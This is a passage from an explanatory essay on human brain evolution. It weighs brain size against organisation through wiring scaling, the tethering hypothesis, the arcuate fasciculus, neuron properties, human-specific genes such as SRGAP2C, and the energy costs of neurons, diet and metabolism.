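If each of N neurons sends a link to every other, the network needs N(N − 1) links, which is nearly N². The human cortex has 16 billion neurons, so each would need about 16 billion outgoing links, or about 2.6 × 10²⁰ in all. No brain is wired like this, but the number of links still grows roughly as N² if each neuron links to a fixed percentage of the others. The table shows what happens if each neuron instead keeps the same number of links as the network grows.

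| Neurons | Links if all connect | Links if each neuron keeps 99 | Share of possible links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 100% |
| 200 | 39,800 | 19,800 | 50% |
| 400 | 159,600 | 39,600 | 25% |

Real brains fall between these extremes. Hofman estimates that the human cortex has three times as many processing units (small columns of neurons) as a rhesus macaque's, and six times as many myelinated axons. Connecting the same share of possible pairs of units would take about nine times as many axons, so the share connected in humans is about a third lower than in macaques.

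White matter would outgrow grey matter even if no neuron changed its pattern of connections, because axons need to be longer in a bigger brain. Assume the number of long-distance axons rises in proportion to the volume of grey matter, G, and their length rises with the width of the brain, or G^(1/3). If their thickness stays the same, the volume of white matter rises as G × G^(1/3) = G^(4/3), so doubling the grey matter multiplies the white matter by about 2.5. Hofman gives the same exponent for the growth of white matter in evolution.

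Dividing the network into local groups saves most of this wiring. If the 400 neurons in the table are split into 20 groups of 20, connecting everything within each group takes 7,600 links, and one link each way between every pair of groups takes another 380. The total is 5% of the links needed for full connection, yet a signal can get from any neuron to any other in three steps or fewer. Larger brains should therefore evolve to be more modular, with dense connections within groups and few between them. The two hemispheres should also become more independent, since the links between them are long. Hofman suggests that functions which depend on rapid local processing, such as language, would then tend to become concentrated in one hemisphere.

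Differences in wiring are hard to use as evidence against scale when a larger brain would be expected to have them. Ardesch and colleagues found that the human cortex was slightly more modular than the chimpanzee's (0.463 compared with 0.457) and that connections between the hemispheres were slightly less central. Someone who knew only that human brains were three times as big could have predicted both. Ardesch and colleagues leave open whether brain growth was the main cause of the differences they found.

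### The tethering hypothesis

Larger brains might also develop new kinds of network. In 2013 the neuroscientists Randy Buckner and Fenna Krienen proposed that association cortex owes its unusual wiring to its distance from the sensory areas. Early in development, gradients of signalling molecules and input from the senses fix the positions of the primary areas. These areas act as anchors, and the cortex near them forms chains that process sensory information step by step. In a small brain, nearly all the cortex is close to an anchor. If the cortex expands and the primary areas grow much less, large zones end up far from any anchor. Buckner and Krienen call this cortex "untethered". Its parts connect with each other over long distances because they are free of the signals that organise sensory areas.

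Adult brains largely fit the hypothesis. *The Organization of Local and Distant Functional Connectivity in the Human Brain* reports that early sensory areas have mostly local connections, while prefrontal and lateral temporal areas are hubs of widespread networks. Cortical areas also expanded unequally. *Genetic mapping and evolutionary analysis of human-expanded cognitive networks* compared 30 people with 29 chimpanzees and found that some frontal association areas had expanded up to fourfold, compared with 1.2- to 1.4-fold for primary motor and touch areas. However, the lingual gyrus, which is largely visual, had expanded 2.9-fold. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* reports that the language network has the same general layout as other association networks. One would expect this if a common process had produced them all.

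*The Brain's Topographical Organization Shapes Dynamic Interaction Patterns That Support Flexible Behavior* tests the idea on a small scale by comparing two neighbouring control networks. The network further from sensory and motor areas had expanded more between macaques and humans (p = 0.039), and its connections were less similar across the two species (p = 0.002). These results give the idea some support, but they come from adult brains, so they can't show that weaker developmental signals caused the pattern.

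If the hypothesis is right, scale and organisation are compatible explanations of human cognition. A larger cortex would reorganise itself, and human thought could then depend on the new long-distance networks. Evolution would not have needed to select for those networks separately, and any primate that grew a human-sized cortex should develop similar ones.

### Telling the effects of size from selection

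The most direct way to separate the two would be to test each connection against an allometric line, as anatomists do with brain regions. Total white matter lies close to its line, so there is little reason to suspect anything besides growth. Prefrontal white matter may be an exception, but its size is disputed. For most individual connections, the studies cover only two or three species, which is too few to draw a reliable line.

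Small brains with some human-like features offer another way to separate the effects of size and organisation. *Evolutionary Convergence of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Marmosets and Humans* uses tracers and diffusion MRI to show an arcuate-like pathway between auditory and frontal cortex in marmosets. Marmoset brains are tiny, so the pathway doesn't require a large brain, though this doesn't tell us about the middle temporal branch. Rilling cites the anthropologist Ralph Holloway, who pointed out that some people with microcephaly have brains no larger than a chimpanzee's, yet their behaviour is often more human than ape-like. This is striking evidence that organisation matters, but these brains developed abnormally and belong to people raised among speakers. Holloway also argued from fossil braincases that the visual cortex had shrunk in australopiths before the brain expanded, but his argument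 depends on the position of one groove, which anatomists have disputed.

Brain growth should affect neighbouring connections of similar length in much the same way, whereas selection could favour one of them. The change in the arcuate fits selection better, because its middle temporal branch went from far weaker than the superior branch to clearly stronger. Uneven growth of the cortex could also explain this, but the middle temporal region is only about three times larger in humans than in chimpanzees, which seems too small a difference to shift the ratio between the branches a hundredfold on its own. *What is special about the human arcuate fasciculus?* (Eichert, Verhagen and colleagues, 2019) compared the bundle in humans and macaques and also concluded that cortical expansion could not fully account for the difference.

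Rilling uses the arcuate to argue against Stephen Jay Gould's suggestion that language was a by-product of selection for bigger brains. The specificity of the change in the arcuate supports Rilling's argument. Another specific change may be the strong link between the human motor area for the larynx and both the areas for touch and the inferior parietal lobe. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* lists this link among the pathways that are stronger in humans or unique to them. The link is clearly useful for speech, but that alone does not establish how it evolved.

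Experience complicates the comparison because it could strengthen a connection without any change in brain size or genes. Becker and colleagues found a stronger middle temporal branch on the left in 19 of the 20 humans, eight of the nine zoo chimpanzees they could assess, and two of six wild chimpanzees. The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, but earlier work found similar leftward shifts in chimpanzees trained to imitate people. Bryant and colleagues also mention a study in which adult humans differed from adult macaques in both parts of Broca's area, while human infants differed in only one. Some of the connectivity that looks evolved in adults may therefore come from growing up with language.

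The greater modularity, the weaker links between hemispheres and the overall growth of white matter don't pass these tests, because brain size predicts all of them. The greater centrality of connections between association areas doesn't clearly pass either, since tethering could produce it. The middle temporal branch of the arcuate comes closest to passing. Scans of gibbons, orangutans and gorillas as detailed as Becker's would show whether this branch gets steadily stronger as ape brains get bigger. If it does, the human branch might be less exceptional than it looks beside the chimpanzee's.

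## How human neurons, genes and brain development differ

Neuron counts and maps of fibre bundles do not measure how individual neurons differ between species. If each human neuron does more than an ape's, human brains could be organised differently in a way that neither method detects. Several teams argue that human neurons are more complex, but much of their evidence compares people with mice or rats. Monkeys and apes may also have any trait that distinguishes humans from rodents, so these comparisons alone cannot show that a trait is unique to humans.

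Most of the work concerns pyramidal neurons. *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* (Hrvoj-Mihic, Bienvenu and colleagues, 2013) reports that they make up 70–85% of the neurons in the cortex. A pyramidal neuron has one main dendrite pointing towards the brain's surface and several shorter ones around the cell body. Small knobs on the dendrites, called spines, receive excitatory signals, which push the neuron towards firing.

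### Dendrites and synapses

*Of mice and men* (Kanari, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared layers 2 and 3 of the temporal cortex in humans and mice. Anatomists number the six layers of the cortex from the surface inwards. The last row of this table is the paper's figure for synapses divided by its figure for neurons.

| | Human | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per mm³ | 25,700 | 137,600 |
| Dendrite length per neuron | 11.6 mm | 5.5 mm |
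| Synapses per mm³ | 1.18 billion | 2.66 billion |
| Synapses per micrometre of dendrite | 0.88 | 2.15 |
| Synapses per neuron | 46,000 | 19,000 |

Human neurons are clearly bigger than mouse neurons, but it is harder to say how many more synapses each one has. Multiplying dendrite length by synapses per micrometre gives about 10,000 synapses for a human neuron and 12,000 for a mouse neuron, which removes the human advantage. The two calculations disagree because the measured dendrites are too short to hold all the synapses in the tissue, especially in humans, perhaps partly because slicing the tissue cuts off some branches.

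The result also depends on which part of the cortex is compared. *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* reports that mouse neurons have more spines than neurons in a macaque's primary visual cortex but fewer than those in its prefrontal cortex. Spine numbers show no such increase between areas in mice. Comparing only visual areas could therefore suggest that mouse neurons are more complex.

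In macaques, chimpanzees and humans, pyramidal neurons are longer, more branched and more spiny in the prefrontal cortex than in the primary sensory areas. Hrvoj-Mihic and colleagues report that human neurons are usually the most complex in matching areas, with the greatest difference in the prefrontal cortex. Humans therefore seem to differ from apes in the same direction as apes and monkeys differ among themselves. According to *Pyramidal cell development*, these neurons are more complex and spiny in primate species with a larger granular prefrontal cortex. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes longer dendrites and more spines in most large-brained species, not just humans.

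Brain growth alone should produce some of this increase. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that synapses have about the same average size in different species. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* predicts that the number of synapses per unit of volume should also stay constant. If so, each neuron must have more synapses where neurons are sparser. If neurons in the human cortex really are two-thirds as dense as in a chimpanzee's, each would have about 1.5 times as many synapses without any separate change in how neurons develop. However, the number of synapses per unit of volume is roughly constant at best, since the mouse and human figures above differ by more than a factor of two.

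### Electrical compartments

Longer dendrites can change how a neuron handles its inputs. A signal that arrives far out on a dendrite weakens on its way to the cell body, where it can influence whether the neuron fires. If signals weaken enough along the way, the outer dendrite becomes a partly separate compartment that combines its own inputs. A neuron with several such compartments might work like a small network.

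*Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons* (Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues, 2018) tested this in layer 5 of the temporal cortex, using rat brains and tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. The researchers placed fine electrodes at two points on the same neuron so they could inject current at one and measure how much of the voltage reached the other.

Signals travelling towards the cell body lost half their strength over almost the same distance in rats (453 micrometres) and humans (456). But human dendrites are much longer. In the team's example recordings from outer dendrites, the recording site was 531 micrometres from the cell body in a rat and 1,374 in a human. If a signal halved every 455 micrometres, it would reach the cell body with about 45% of its strength in the rat and only 12% in the human.

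Dendrites can boost weak signals by producing electrical spikes of their own. In rats, these spikes often set off a rapid burst of firing at the cell body. Human dendritic spikes were smaller and briefer, and some died out before reaching the cell body. Holding the voltage at a rat's cell body constant, so that it could not fire, made the rat's dendritic spikes look like human ones. This suggests that the human spikes are weak mainly because the dendrite is far from the cell body, rather than because it has different kinds of channels.

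The comparison with rats can't show whether chimpanzee neurons are as compartmentalised as human ones. Bigger brains have a thicker cortex with longer dendrites, so brain size could explain much of the difference between humans and rats. Compartmentalisation might allow more processing within each neuron, but it also gives distant inputs less influence over the neuron's output, so it isn't obviously an advantage.

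In *Signature morpho-electric, transcriptomic, and dendritic properties*, Kalmbach, Hodge and colleagues (2021) found that differences between human and rodent neurons of the same layer 5 type were often smaller than differences between types within one species. If the human and rat recordings included different mixtures of types, some of the apparent species difference could come from that mismatch.

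### Ion channels in ten mammals

*Allometric rules for mammalian cortical layer 5 neuron biophysics* (Beaulieu-Laroche, Brown and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that human neurons break a general rule. The team studied ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane that produce electrical signals by letting charged atoms through. The ten species were Etruscan shrews, gerbils, mice, rats, guinea pigs, ferrets, rabbits, marmosets, macaques and humans.

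A large neuron has less membrane for its volume than a small one, so if every species had the same number of channels per unit of membrane, a cortex made of large neurons would have fewer channels per cubic millimetre. In the nine non-human species, larger neurons had more channels per unit of membrane, which kept the number per cubic millimetre of cortex the same. Human cortex had far fewer channels than this pattern predicts. *One Disorder, Two Brains* puts its conductance, a measure of how easily current passes through the channels, at about a quarter of the predicted value.

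In MIT News's *Study finds a striking difference between neurons of humans and other mammals*, Mark Harnett, who led the study, suggested that having fewer channels saves energy, which the brain could spend on more complex synapses or faster firing. The recordings don't show where any saved energy goes.

Marmosets and macaques follow the rule, so this finding separates humans from at least some other primates. It can't separate them from apes, which the team did not test. Brain size could also explain the finding, because the rule might fail in very large brains. The species covered a 14,000-fold range of brain sizes, as *Beyond scaling* notes, but none had a brain between a macaque's and a human's in size. Recordings from chimpanzees, whose brains fall in that gap, would help to show whether the change is specific to humans, and recordings from elephants would show whether it comes with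 size. The human tissue also came from people with epilepsy, a disorder of electrical activity, so it is not an ideal sample for this question.

### Dendrite shape and network complexity

Kanari's team used its measurements to test whether the shape of human neurons would produce a more complex network. They built two computer models of layers 2 and 3, each a cylinder with a radius of 476 micrometres. They filled one with 10,621 human pyramidal neurons and the other with 14,377 from mice, along with inhibitory neurons, which restrain the firing of others. They recorded a possible synapse wherever an axon came within two micrometres of a dendrite, then discarded these at random until each network had 4% of all the connections it could have.

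To measure complexity, they counted *directed simplices*, which are groups of neurons in which every pair is connected and all the connections follow a single order from first neuron to last. For example, if A connects to B and C, and B connects to C, the three form a directed simplex. A loop in which A connects to B, B to C and C back to A doesn't count, because it has no first or last neuron.

The human pyramidal network had about three times as many simplices as the mouse network, and larger ones, even though human neurons were sparser and received fewer connections on average (538 compared with 712). The largest simplices had dimension 12 in the human network and 9 in the mouse network, which by the usual definition means groups of 13 and 10 neurons.

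The team then built a hybrid network with human cell density, cortical thickness and axons, but with mouse dendrites scaled up to human length. Its pyramidal neurons formed about as many simplices as the mouse network's, so longer dendrites were not enough to produce the human network's complexity. Human pyramidal neurons also have more branches near the cell body, and Kanari and colleagues attribute the network's complexity to this shape. Density mattered more among inhibitory neurons, which made up 30% of the human neurons and 12% of the mouse neurons.

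The hybrid tests dendrite shape well within the model, but its relevance to real brains is less clear because brains don't form synapses at random. The team also says that its networks can't be compared directly with biological circuits. Many of the human axons were incomplete, which probably made the human simplex count too low.

The study also cannot show that neuron number matters less than neuron shape for human abilities. Each model has roughly 15,000 to 17,000 neurons, so comparing them cannot show the effect of having billions more. The researchers calculated that more complex dendrites could store more information, but they did not test whether a network with more simplices learns or reasons better. Because the study compared humans only with mice, the extra branches could be common to all large primates.

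### Genes that change neuron number, synapses and firing

Genetic changes found only in humans are useful because researchers can add or remove them one at a time. Many are duplications, in which part of the genome was copied and the copy then evolved separately. These are some of the best-studied changes:

| Gene | Main effect | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| *ARHGAP11B*, *NOTCH2NL* | More of the cells that produce neurons | Scale |
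| *SRGAP2B*, *SRGAP2C* | More synapses, which mature more slowly | Organisation |
| *CBLN2* (lost regulatory DNA) | More synapses in the prefrontal cortex | Organisation |
| *LRRC37B* | Some neurons fire less readily | Organisation |

Neurons come from progenitors, cells that can either divide into two progenitors or start producing neurons. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* reports that *ARHGAP11B* and *NOTCH2NL* both make progenitors more likely to renew themselves. If 1,000 progenitors each produce ten neurons, the total is 10,000. If they all first divide once more into progenitors, the total is 20,000. A small genetic change that delays the switch to producing neurons can therefore have a large effect on the number of neurons.

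Humans have roughly eight billion more cortical neurons than other great apes, which *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* calculates as almost three million extra neurons an hour over the roughly 112 days of neuron production. The same review reports that humans and other great apes have the same proportions of cell types in their cortical layers, which fits the view that the human cortex mostly has more of the same cells.

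Even so, a change in the number of neurons can affect their proportions across layers. Stepien, Vaid and Huttner (2021) explain in *Length of the Neurogenic Period* that the upper layers of the cortex form last, so a longer period of neuron production adds more neurons there than in the deep layers. They cite supporting experiments in rodents. Any difference in the upper layers between humans and mice is therefore weak evidence for a separate change in organisation.

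*CBLN2* and *LRRC37B* are better candidates for a change in organisation. Humans lack some stretches of DNA that control *CBLN2*, and *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* (Libé-Philippot, 2025) links this loss to higher activity of the gene and more synapses. Humans and chimpanzees both have *LRRC37B*, but its protein appears at the start of the axon, where a neuron begins to fire, in some human neurons and not in chimpanzee neurons. When researchers made mouse neurons produce the protein, the neurons became less excitable, because the protein strengthens the natural inhibition of sodium channels.

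Libé-Philippot suggests that lower excitability might keep signals accurate in neurons with many inputs, which is plausible but untested. Lower excitability also doesn't apply to every human neuron. *Adaptations of the axon initial segment in fast-spiking interneurons* found that one type of inhibitory neuron fires at a lower threshold in humans than in mice.

### Slower development and learning

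*Neoteny* is slowed development, so that juvenile features last longer. In the brain, the most important of these may be the period when neurons readily form new synapses. Libé-Philippot gives approximate durations for three species:

| | Human | Macaque | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the cortex before birth | Months | Weeks | Days |
| Forming synapses | 5–10 years | Months | Weeks |

The evidence from chimpanzees is more indirect. Hrvoj-Mihic and colleagues report that genes involved in forming synapses reach peak activity later in humans than in chimpanzees or macaques, and that human pyramidal neurons take longer to develop than those of other primates, especially in parts of the prefrontal cortex.

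Slower development could increase ability without adding neurons, because the brain would get more experience while it is easiest to reshape. Experience affects which synapses the brain keeps, and a child hears years of speech and watches years of skilled behaviour while these connections are still forming. If the process ended in the first year, later learning would have to rely on largely settled circuits. But human children also have a longer childhood and a great deal of teaching, so their abilities don't show how much slow synaptic development contributes.

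When researchers transplant human, chimpanzee or mouse neurons into a mouse's cortex, the neurons develop at the pace of their own species, so the size of the surrounding brain can't be setting that pace. Larger-brained animals do generally develop more slowly, though, and evolution could have slowed human neurons because larger brains need more time. In that case, scale and neoteny would have evolved together.

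Studies also disagree about how slowly primate synapses develop. *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* concludes that cortical synapses develop on the same schedule in both groups, contrary to the macaque and mouse timings above. It points out that researchers have measured synapses in many ways, each with different errors, which makes timings from different studies hard to compare. If macaques and mice do share a schedule, slow synapse development is not a general feature of primates, though there could still be a delay specific to humans. Counting synapses by the same method in humans, chimpanzees and macaques would help test this.

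### Testing SRGAP2C

*SRGAP2C* is the most direct test of whether slower synapses matter. This incomplete copy of *SRGAP2A*, a gene all mammals have, arose about 2.4 million years ago. Schmidt, Kupferman and colleagues (2019) explain in *The human-specific paralogs SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C differentially modulate SRGAP2A-dependent synaptic development* that the original gene's protein limits the number of synapses and helps them mature. The human copy's protein binds to the original protein and blocks both effects. *SRGAP2B* has a similar but weaker effect, according to *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*.

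Libé-Philippot describes an experiment that reduced the activity of both copies in human neurons transplanted into mouse cortex. After 18 months, the neurons had as many synapses for their size as neurons in children aged five to ten. So the two genes seem necessary for the slow pace of human synapse development. Mice given *SRGAP2C* had more synapses from other parts of the cortex and did better on tasks that depend on sensory cortex.

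Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, put the gene into macaques. They attached it to a genetic switch that is active in neurons and used a virus to insert it into eggs. This produced eight live-born monkeys and seven fetuses, each carrying one to six copies of the gene.

The team scanned four of the monkeys and four ordinary macaques ten times between the ages of three months and three years. At three months, the monkeys with *SRGAP2C* had smaller brains. The ordinary monkeys' brains reached their largest volume during the study, while those of the monkeys with *SRGAP2C* were still growing at three years. Their brains therefore grew more slowly and for longer, as neoteny would predict. The number of gene copies made no detectable difference.

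At two years, the researchers examined spines in two monkeys from each group. In the area for touch, the monkeys with the human gene had more thin spines, an immature type. In the prefrontal cortex, they did not have more spines overall, but they had fewer of one mature type. Dendrite branching did not change. The direction of these results fits slower maturation, but the statistical tests treated the seven to nine dendrites from each monkey as separate data points. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it comes from only two animals per group.

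At three to four years, the monkeys with *SRGAP2C* were slower than ordinary monkeys at taking food out of small holes. At seven to eight years, they were faster and succeeded more often. This reversal is consistent with the idea that slow development eventually improves ability. In another task, food lay behind a transparent barrier and the monkeys had to reach it through holes. Those with the gene scored higher and made fewer attempts to grab the food directly.

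Meng and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign of better cognition as well as better movement. But the task is much like the transparent cylinder task used to compare species, so it is similarly unclear what it measures. With so few monkeys and so many measurements, some differences could be due to chance. The gene also affected more than synapses. Fetuses with it had extra deep-layer neurons at one of the three ages examined, so any benefit might not come from neoteny.

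Still, the work on *SRGAP2C* is better evidence about cognition than the findings on dendrites, compartments, ion channels or *LRRC37B*, because the studies behind those findings did not test behaviour. It suggests that a change affecting synapses can improve some skills in a brain far smaller than a human's. The improvements were in movement, sensory tasks and perhaps restraint, which are very different from language or mathematics.

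The transplant experiment also showed that *SRGAP2A* competes with another gene, *SYNGAP1*, to set the pace at which synapses develop. People with only one working copy of *SYNGAP1* often have intellectual disability or autism, and human neurons with this defect form synapses too early. Losing the delay may therefore harm cognition, but *SYNGAP1* has other functions at the synapse, so the disability could have a different cause. Even if a human brain needs the delay, it would not necessarily make an ape's brain more capable.

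## What neural tissue costs in energy

The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's body mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives a slightly higher human share of 20–25%, compared with about 8% for anthropoid primates and 3–4% for most mammals. If extra neurons make an animal more capable, the energy they need might explain why so few species have many of them. Energy use might also depend on how a brain is built, so measuring it could reveal differences in organisation that neuron counts miss.

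### A nearly fixed cost per neuron

Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that a mammal brain's total use of glucose and oxygen rises with its volume to the power 0.86, so a larger brain uses less energy per gram. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* calculates that a brain 100 times larger needs about 50 times as much energy, while a body 100 times larger needs 31 times as much. If brain and body grow in proportion, the brain uses a larger share of the animal's energy.

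In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) combined Karbowski's data with her own neuron counts for six species. To get glucose use per neuron, she multiplied glucose use per gram by brain mass, then divided by the number of neurons. The table gives glucose use in micromoles per minute.

| Species | Glucose use per gram | Neurons | Glucose use per billion neurons |
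|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.89 | 71 million | 5.2 |
| Rat | 0.68 | 200 million | 6.1 |
| Squirrel | 0.60 | 472 million | 7.1 |
| Macaque | 0.36 | 6.4 billion | 4.9 |
| Baboon | 0.44 | 10.9 billion | 6.0 |
| Human | 0.31 | 86 billion | 5.4 |

The number of neurons varies more than a thousandfold across these species, but glucose use per neuron varies by a factor of only 1.4. A billion neurons use an average of 5.79 micromoles of glucose per minute, or about 6 kcal a day. Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain uses so much energy simply because it has so many neurons.

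Her average includes the human figure, so it can't fairly test whether humans fit the rule. The other five species average 5.86, which predicts 504 micromoles per minute for a human brain, only 8% above the measured 468. But an allometric line through glucose use and brain mass in the same five species predicts 423, only 10% below the measured value. Six species are too few to show whether glucose use scales with neuron number or brain mass, though the neuron rule is simpler because it needs only one constant.

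Energy use per neuron varies widely within a brain. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a neuron in the cortex uses about 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. By these estimates, the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex use about 250 kcal a day, nearly half the brain's total. A single average of 6 kcal per billion neurons per day works for most mammals because they divide their neurons between cortex and cerebellum in similar proportions. It would greatly overestimate the energy use of the elephant brain, which has nearly all of its neurons in the cerebellum. The average gives about 1,540 kcal a day for the elephant's 257 billion neurons, while separate estimates for cortex and cerebellum add up to only about 310 kcal.

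### From kilocalories to watts

At 6 kcal a day per billion neurons, the human brain's 86 billion neurons use 516 kcal a day. That is about 25 watts (516 kcal × 4,184 joules per kcal ÷ 86,400 seconds).

Measured rates of glucose and oxygen use give somewhat lower figures. A brain that takes up 468 micromoles of glucose per minute uses about 121 g a day, which provides 450–485 kcal, depending on the energy value assumed per gram. The same brain uses 52.8 ml of oxygen per minute, or 76 litres a day. Burning glucose releases about 5 kcal per litre of oxygen, so this oxygen use corresponds to about 380 kcal a day.

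Kleiber's law provides another check by estimating a mammal's whole-body resting energy use as 70 × M^0.75 kcal a day, where M is body mass in kilograms. For a 70 kg person this gives about 1,690 kcal, and the brain uses a fifth of that.

| Basis of the estimate | Kcal a day | Watts |
|---|---|---|
| 86 billion neurons at 6 kcal per billion | 516 | 25 |
| Measured glucose use | 450–485 | 22–23 |
| Measured oxygen use | 380 | 18 |
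| 20% of resting energy use | 340 | 16 |

The oxygen figure is lower than the glucose figure partly because the brain does not fully burn all the glucose it takes up. The usual estimate of 20 watts is in the middle of the range, and 500 kcal a day is towards the top.

### Signals, spikes and upkeep

A neuron keeps different concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside its membrane. Signals let some of these atoms flow across, and molecular pumps then use energy to move them back. *Neuroscience of Behavior* reports that the brain uses most of its energy to maintain these differences, even when a person shows no outward behaviour.

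In 2001 David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated how much energy each step of signalling uses in the grey matter of rodents. Spikes, the electrical pulses that travel along axons, used 47% of the energy. The effects of glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, on receiving neurons used 34%. Keeping neurons at their resting voltage used 13%, and releasing and recycling transmitter used most of the rest. Most of the energy use therefore depends on how active the neurons are.

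Larger neurons have more membrane to maintain. If they use no more energy overall than small ones, they must use less elsewhere, and *In the Light of Evolution* suggests they might have fewer synapses or less excitatory transmission.

In *The cost of cortical computation* (2003), Peter Lennie used the energy consumed by a spike to estimate how much of the human cortex can be active at once. He calculated that the available energy allows each neuron an average of 0.16 spikes per second, or about one every six seconds. If active neurons fired 16 times a second and all others were silent, only 1% could be active. At 50 spikes a second, the limit would be about 0.3%. The cortex must therefore represent information with a small share of its 16 billion neurons at any moment.

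The exact limit on how many neurons can be active at once is uncertain. Recordings from rats in 2009 showed that a spike can use much less energy than Attwell and Laughlin had assumed, which would allow more neurons to be active. But the brain seems to have little energy to spare. Herculano-Houzel cites measurements in which looking at something raised energy production in the human visual cortex by only 8–12%, while anaesthesia cut the brain's glucose or oxygen use by about 45%.

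William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021) estimated that the human cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication. They defined computation as the work a neuron does in combining its inputs, and communication as sending spikes along axons and releasing transmitter. The 35-fold difference depends on these definitions, since one could reasonably count a spike as part of the computation. Still, it suggests that a brain's wiring affects its energy use, because signals use energy all along an axon, so longer axons use more.

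### A smaller gut

With the predicted 28 billion neurons, a chimpanzee's brain would use about 170 kcal a day, roughly 350 kcal less than a human's. Humans also use a lot of energy for other things. *The aorta in humans and African great apes, and cardiac output* describes an "energetic paradox" in which humans combine large brains and high physical activity with faster reproduction and longer lives than other apes. Hominins must have taken in more energy, used less for something else, or both.

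In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the *expensive-tissue hypothesis*, that a smaller gut freed the energy for the larger human brain. Scientific American's *How Did Human Brains Get to Be so Big?* explains their reasoning. If humans burn no more energy than other primates of their size, the extra energy for the brain must have come from another part of the body. The gut uses a lot of energy and is unusually small in humans. By Aiello and Wheeler's figures, its smaller size saved about as much energy as the extra brain tissue used. However, their comparison covered only humans and a few other anthropoids.

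In 2011 Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler tested the expensive-tissue hypothesis on 100 species of mammals, including 23 primates. They compared organ sizes with fat-free body mass because fat tissue needs little energy. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues, 2016) summarises their finding that species with relatively large brains did not have smaller guts, hearts, lungs, kidneys, spleens or livers. Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* reports that larger-brained mammals tended to carry less fat, and that this correlation was strongest in females and wild animals. Perhaps this is because flexible behaviour and stored fat are alternative ways to survive a food shortage. Humans are an exception, with both large brains and plenty of fat.

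This is strong evidence against a general trade-off between brain and gut in mammals, but it doesn't rule one out in hominins. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* warns that such trade-offs are hard to test because they involve more than two variables. For example, one reported link between brain size and mating system disappeared when researchers also accounted for how the animals foraged. A small human gut might also have resulted from a diet that needed less digestion. In that case, the better diet would have supplied the energy for the brain, and the smaller gut would have saved some more.

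Researchers at Duke University proposed a different trade-off, in which more fuel goes to the brain and less to the muscles. Part of their evidence was the activity of genes for glucose transporters, the proteins that carry glucose into cells. Gene activity is only indirect evidence of how much fuel each tissue uses.

### A higher metabolic rate

Pontzer, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history*, found that humans do not have the ordinary energy budget that the trade-off accounts assume. Their subjects drank water containing heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body in water, while the oxygen leaves in both water and carbon dioxide, so the difference shows how much carbon dioxide the body produced and therefore how much energy it burned. The study covered 141 people and 56 apes, according to Simanaitis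 (2016).

After adjusting for body size and activity, Pontzer and colleagues found that humans used about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. Much of the difference came from a higher basal metabolic rate, the energy the body uses at rest. They say the increase "readily" covers both a larger brain and faster reproduction. That seems a little optimistic for the comparison with chimpanzees, because the extra 350 kcal for the brain would leave only 50 kcal for faster reproduction. If the brain's true energy use is nearer the oxygen-based figure, more would be left.

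Later work supports a high human metabolic rate but contradicts earlier analyses of other primates. In *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism*, Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues (2024) adjusted for body composition, environmental temperature and shared ancestry, and found that other primates burn about as much energy as similar-sized mammals in similar environments. People in several small-scale societies had exceptionally high metabolic rates both at rest and during activity.

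This evidence undermines the main reason for expecting a smaller gut to have offset the energy used by a larger brain. But a higher metabolic rate can't explain where the extra energy came from. The basal rate includes the brain's consumption, so some of the increase is the energy the larger brain uses. Hominins still needed a way to get several hundred more kilocalories a day.

### Cooking and the hours in a day

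Richard Wrangham, a primatologist at Harvard, argues that cooking made this possible because cooked food is easier to chew and yields more energy. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, tried to show that hominins could not have eaten enough raw food. From 11 non-human primate species, they estimated how many kilocalories an animal obtains in an hour of feeding:

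energy per hour = 25.4 × M^0.526

They then used Kleiber's law for the cost of the body and added 6 kcal for each billion neurons:

hours needed = (70 × M^0.75 + 6 × N) ÷ (25.4 × M^0.526)

where M is body mass in kilograms and N is the number of neurons in billions. A 70 kg human needs about 1,690 kcal for the body and 516 for the brain. At 237 kcal per hour, that takes 9.3 hours. With a chimpanzee's 28 billion neurons, the same person would need 7.9 hours.

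The formula gives a daily feeding time of 7.3–7.5 hours for *Australopithecus afarensis* and *Homo habilis*, more than eight for *Homo erectus*, and more than nine for Neanderthals and modern humans. Gorillas feed for nearly eight hours a day on average and sometimes for ten, and orangutans lose weight when fruit is scarce. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel therefore doubt that any ape could sustain much more than eight hours. They find that a primate feeding for eight hours a day could support at most 53 billion neurons, and only if it weighed 24 kg.

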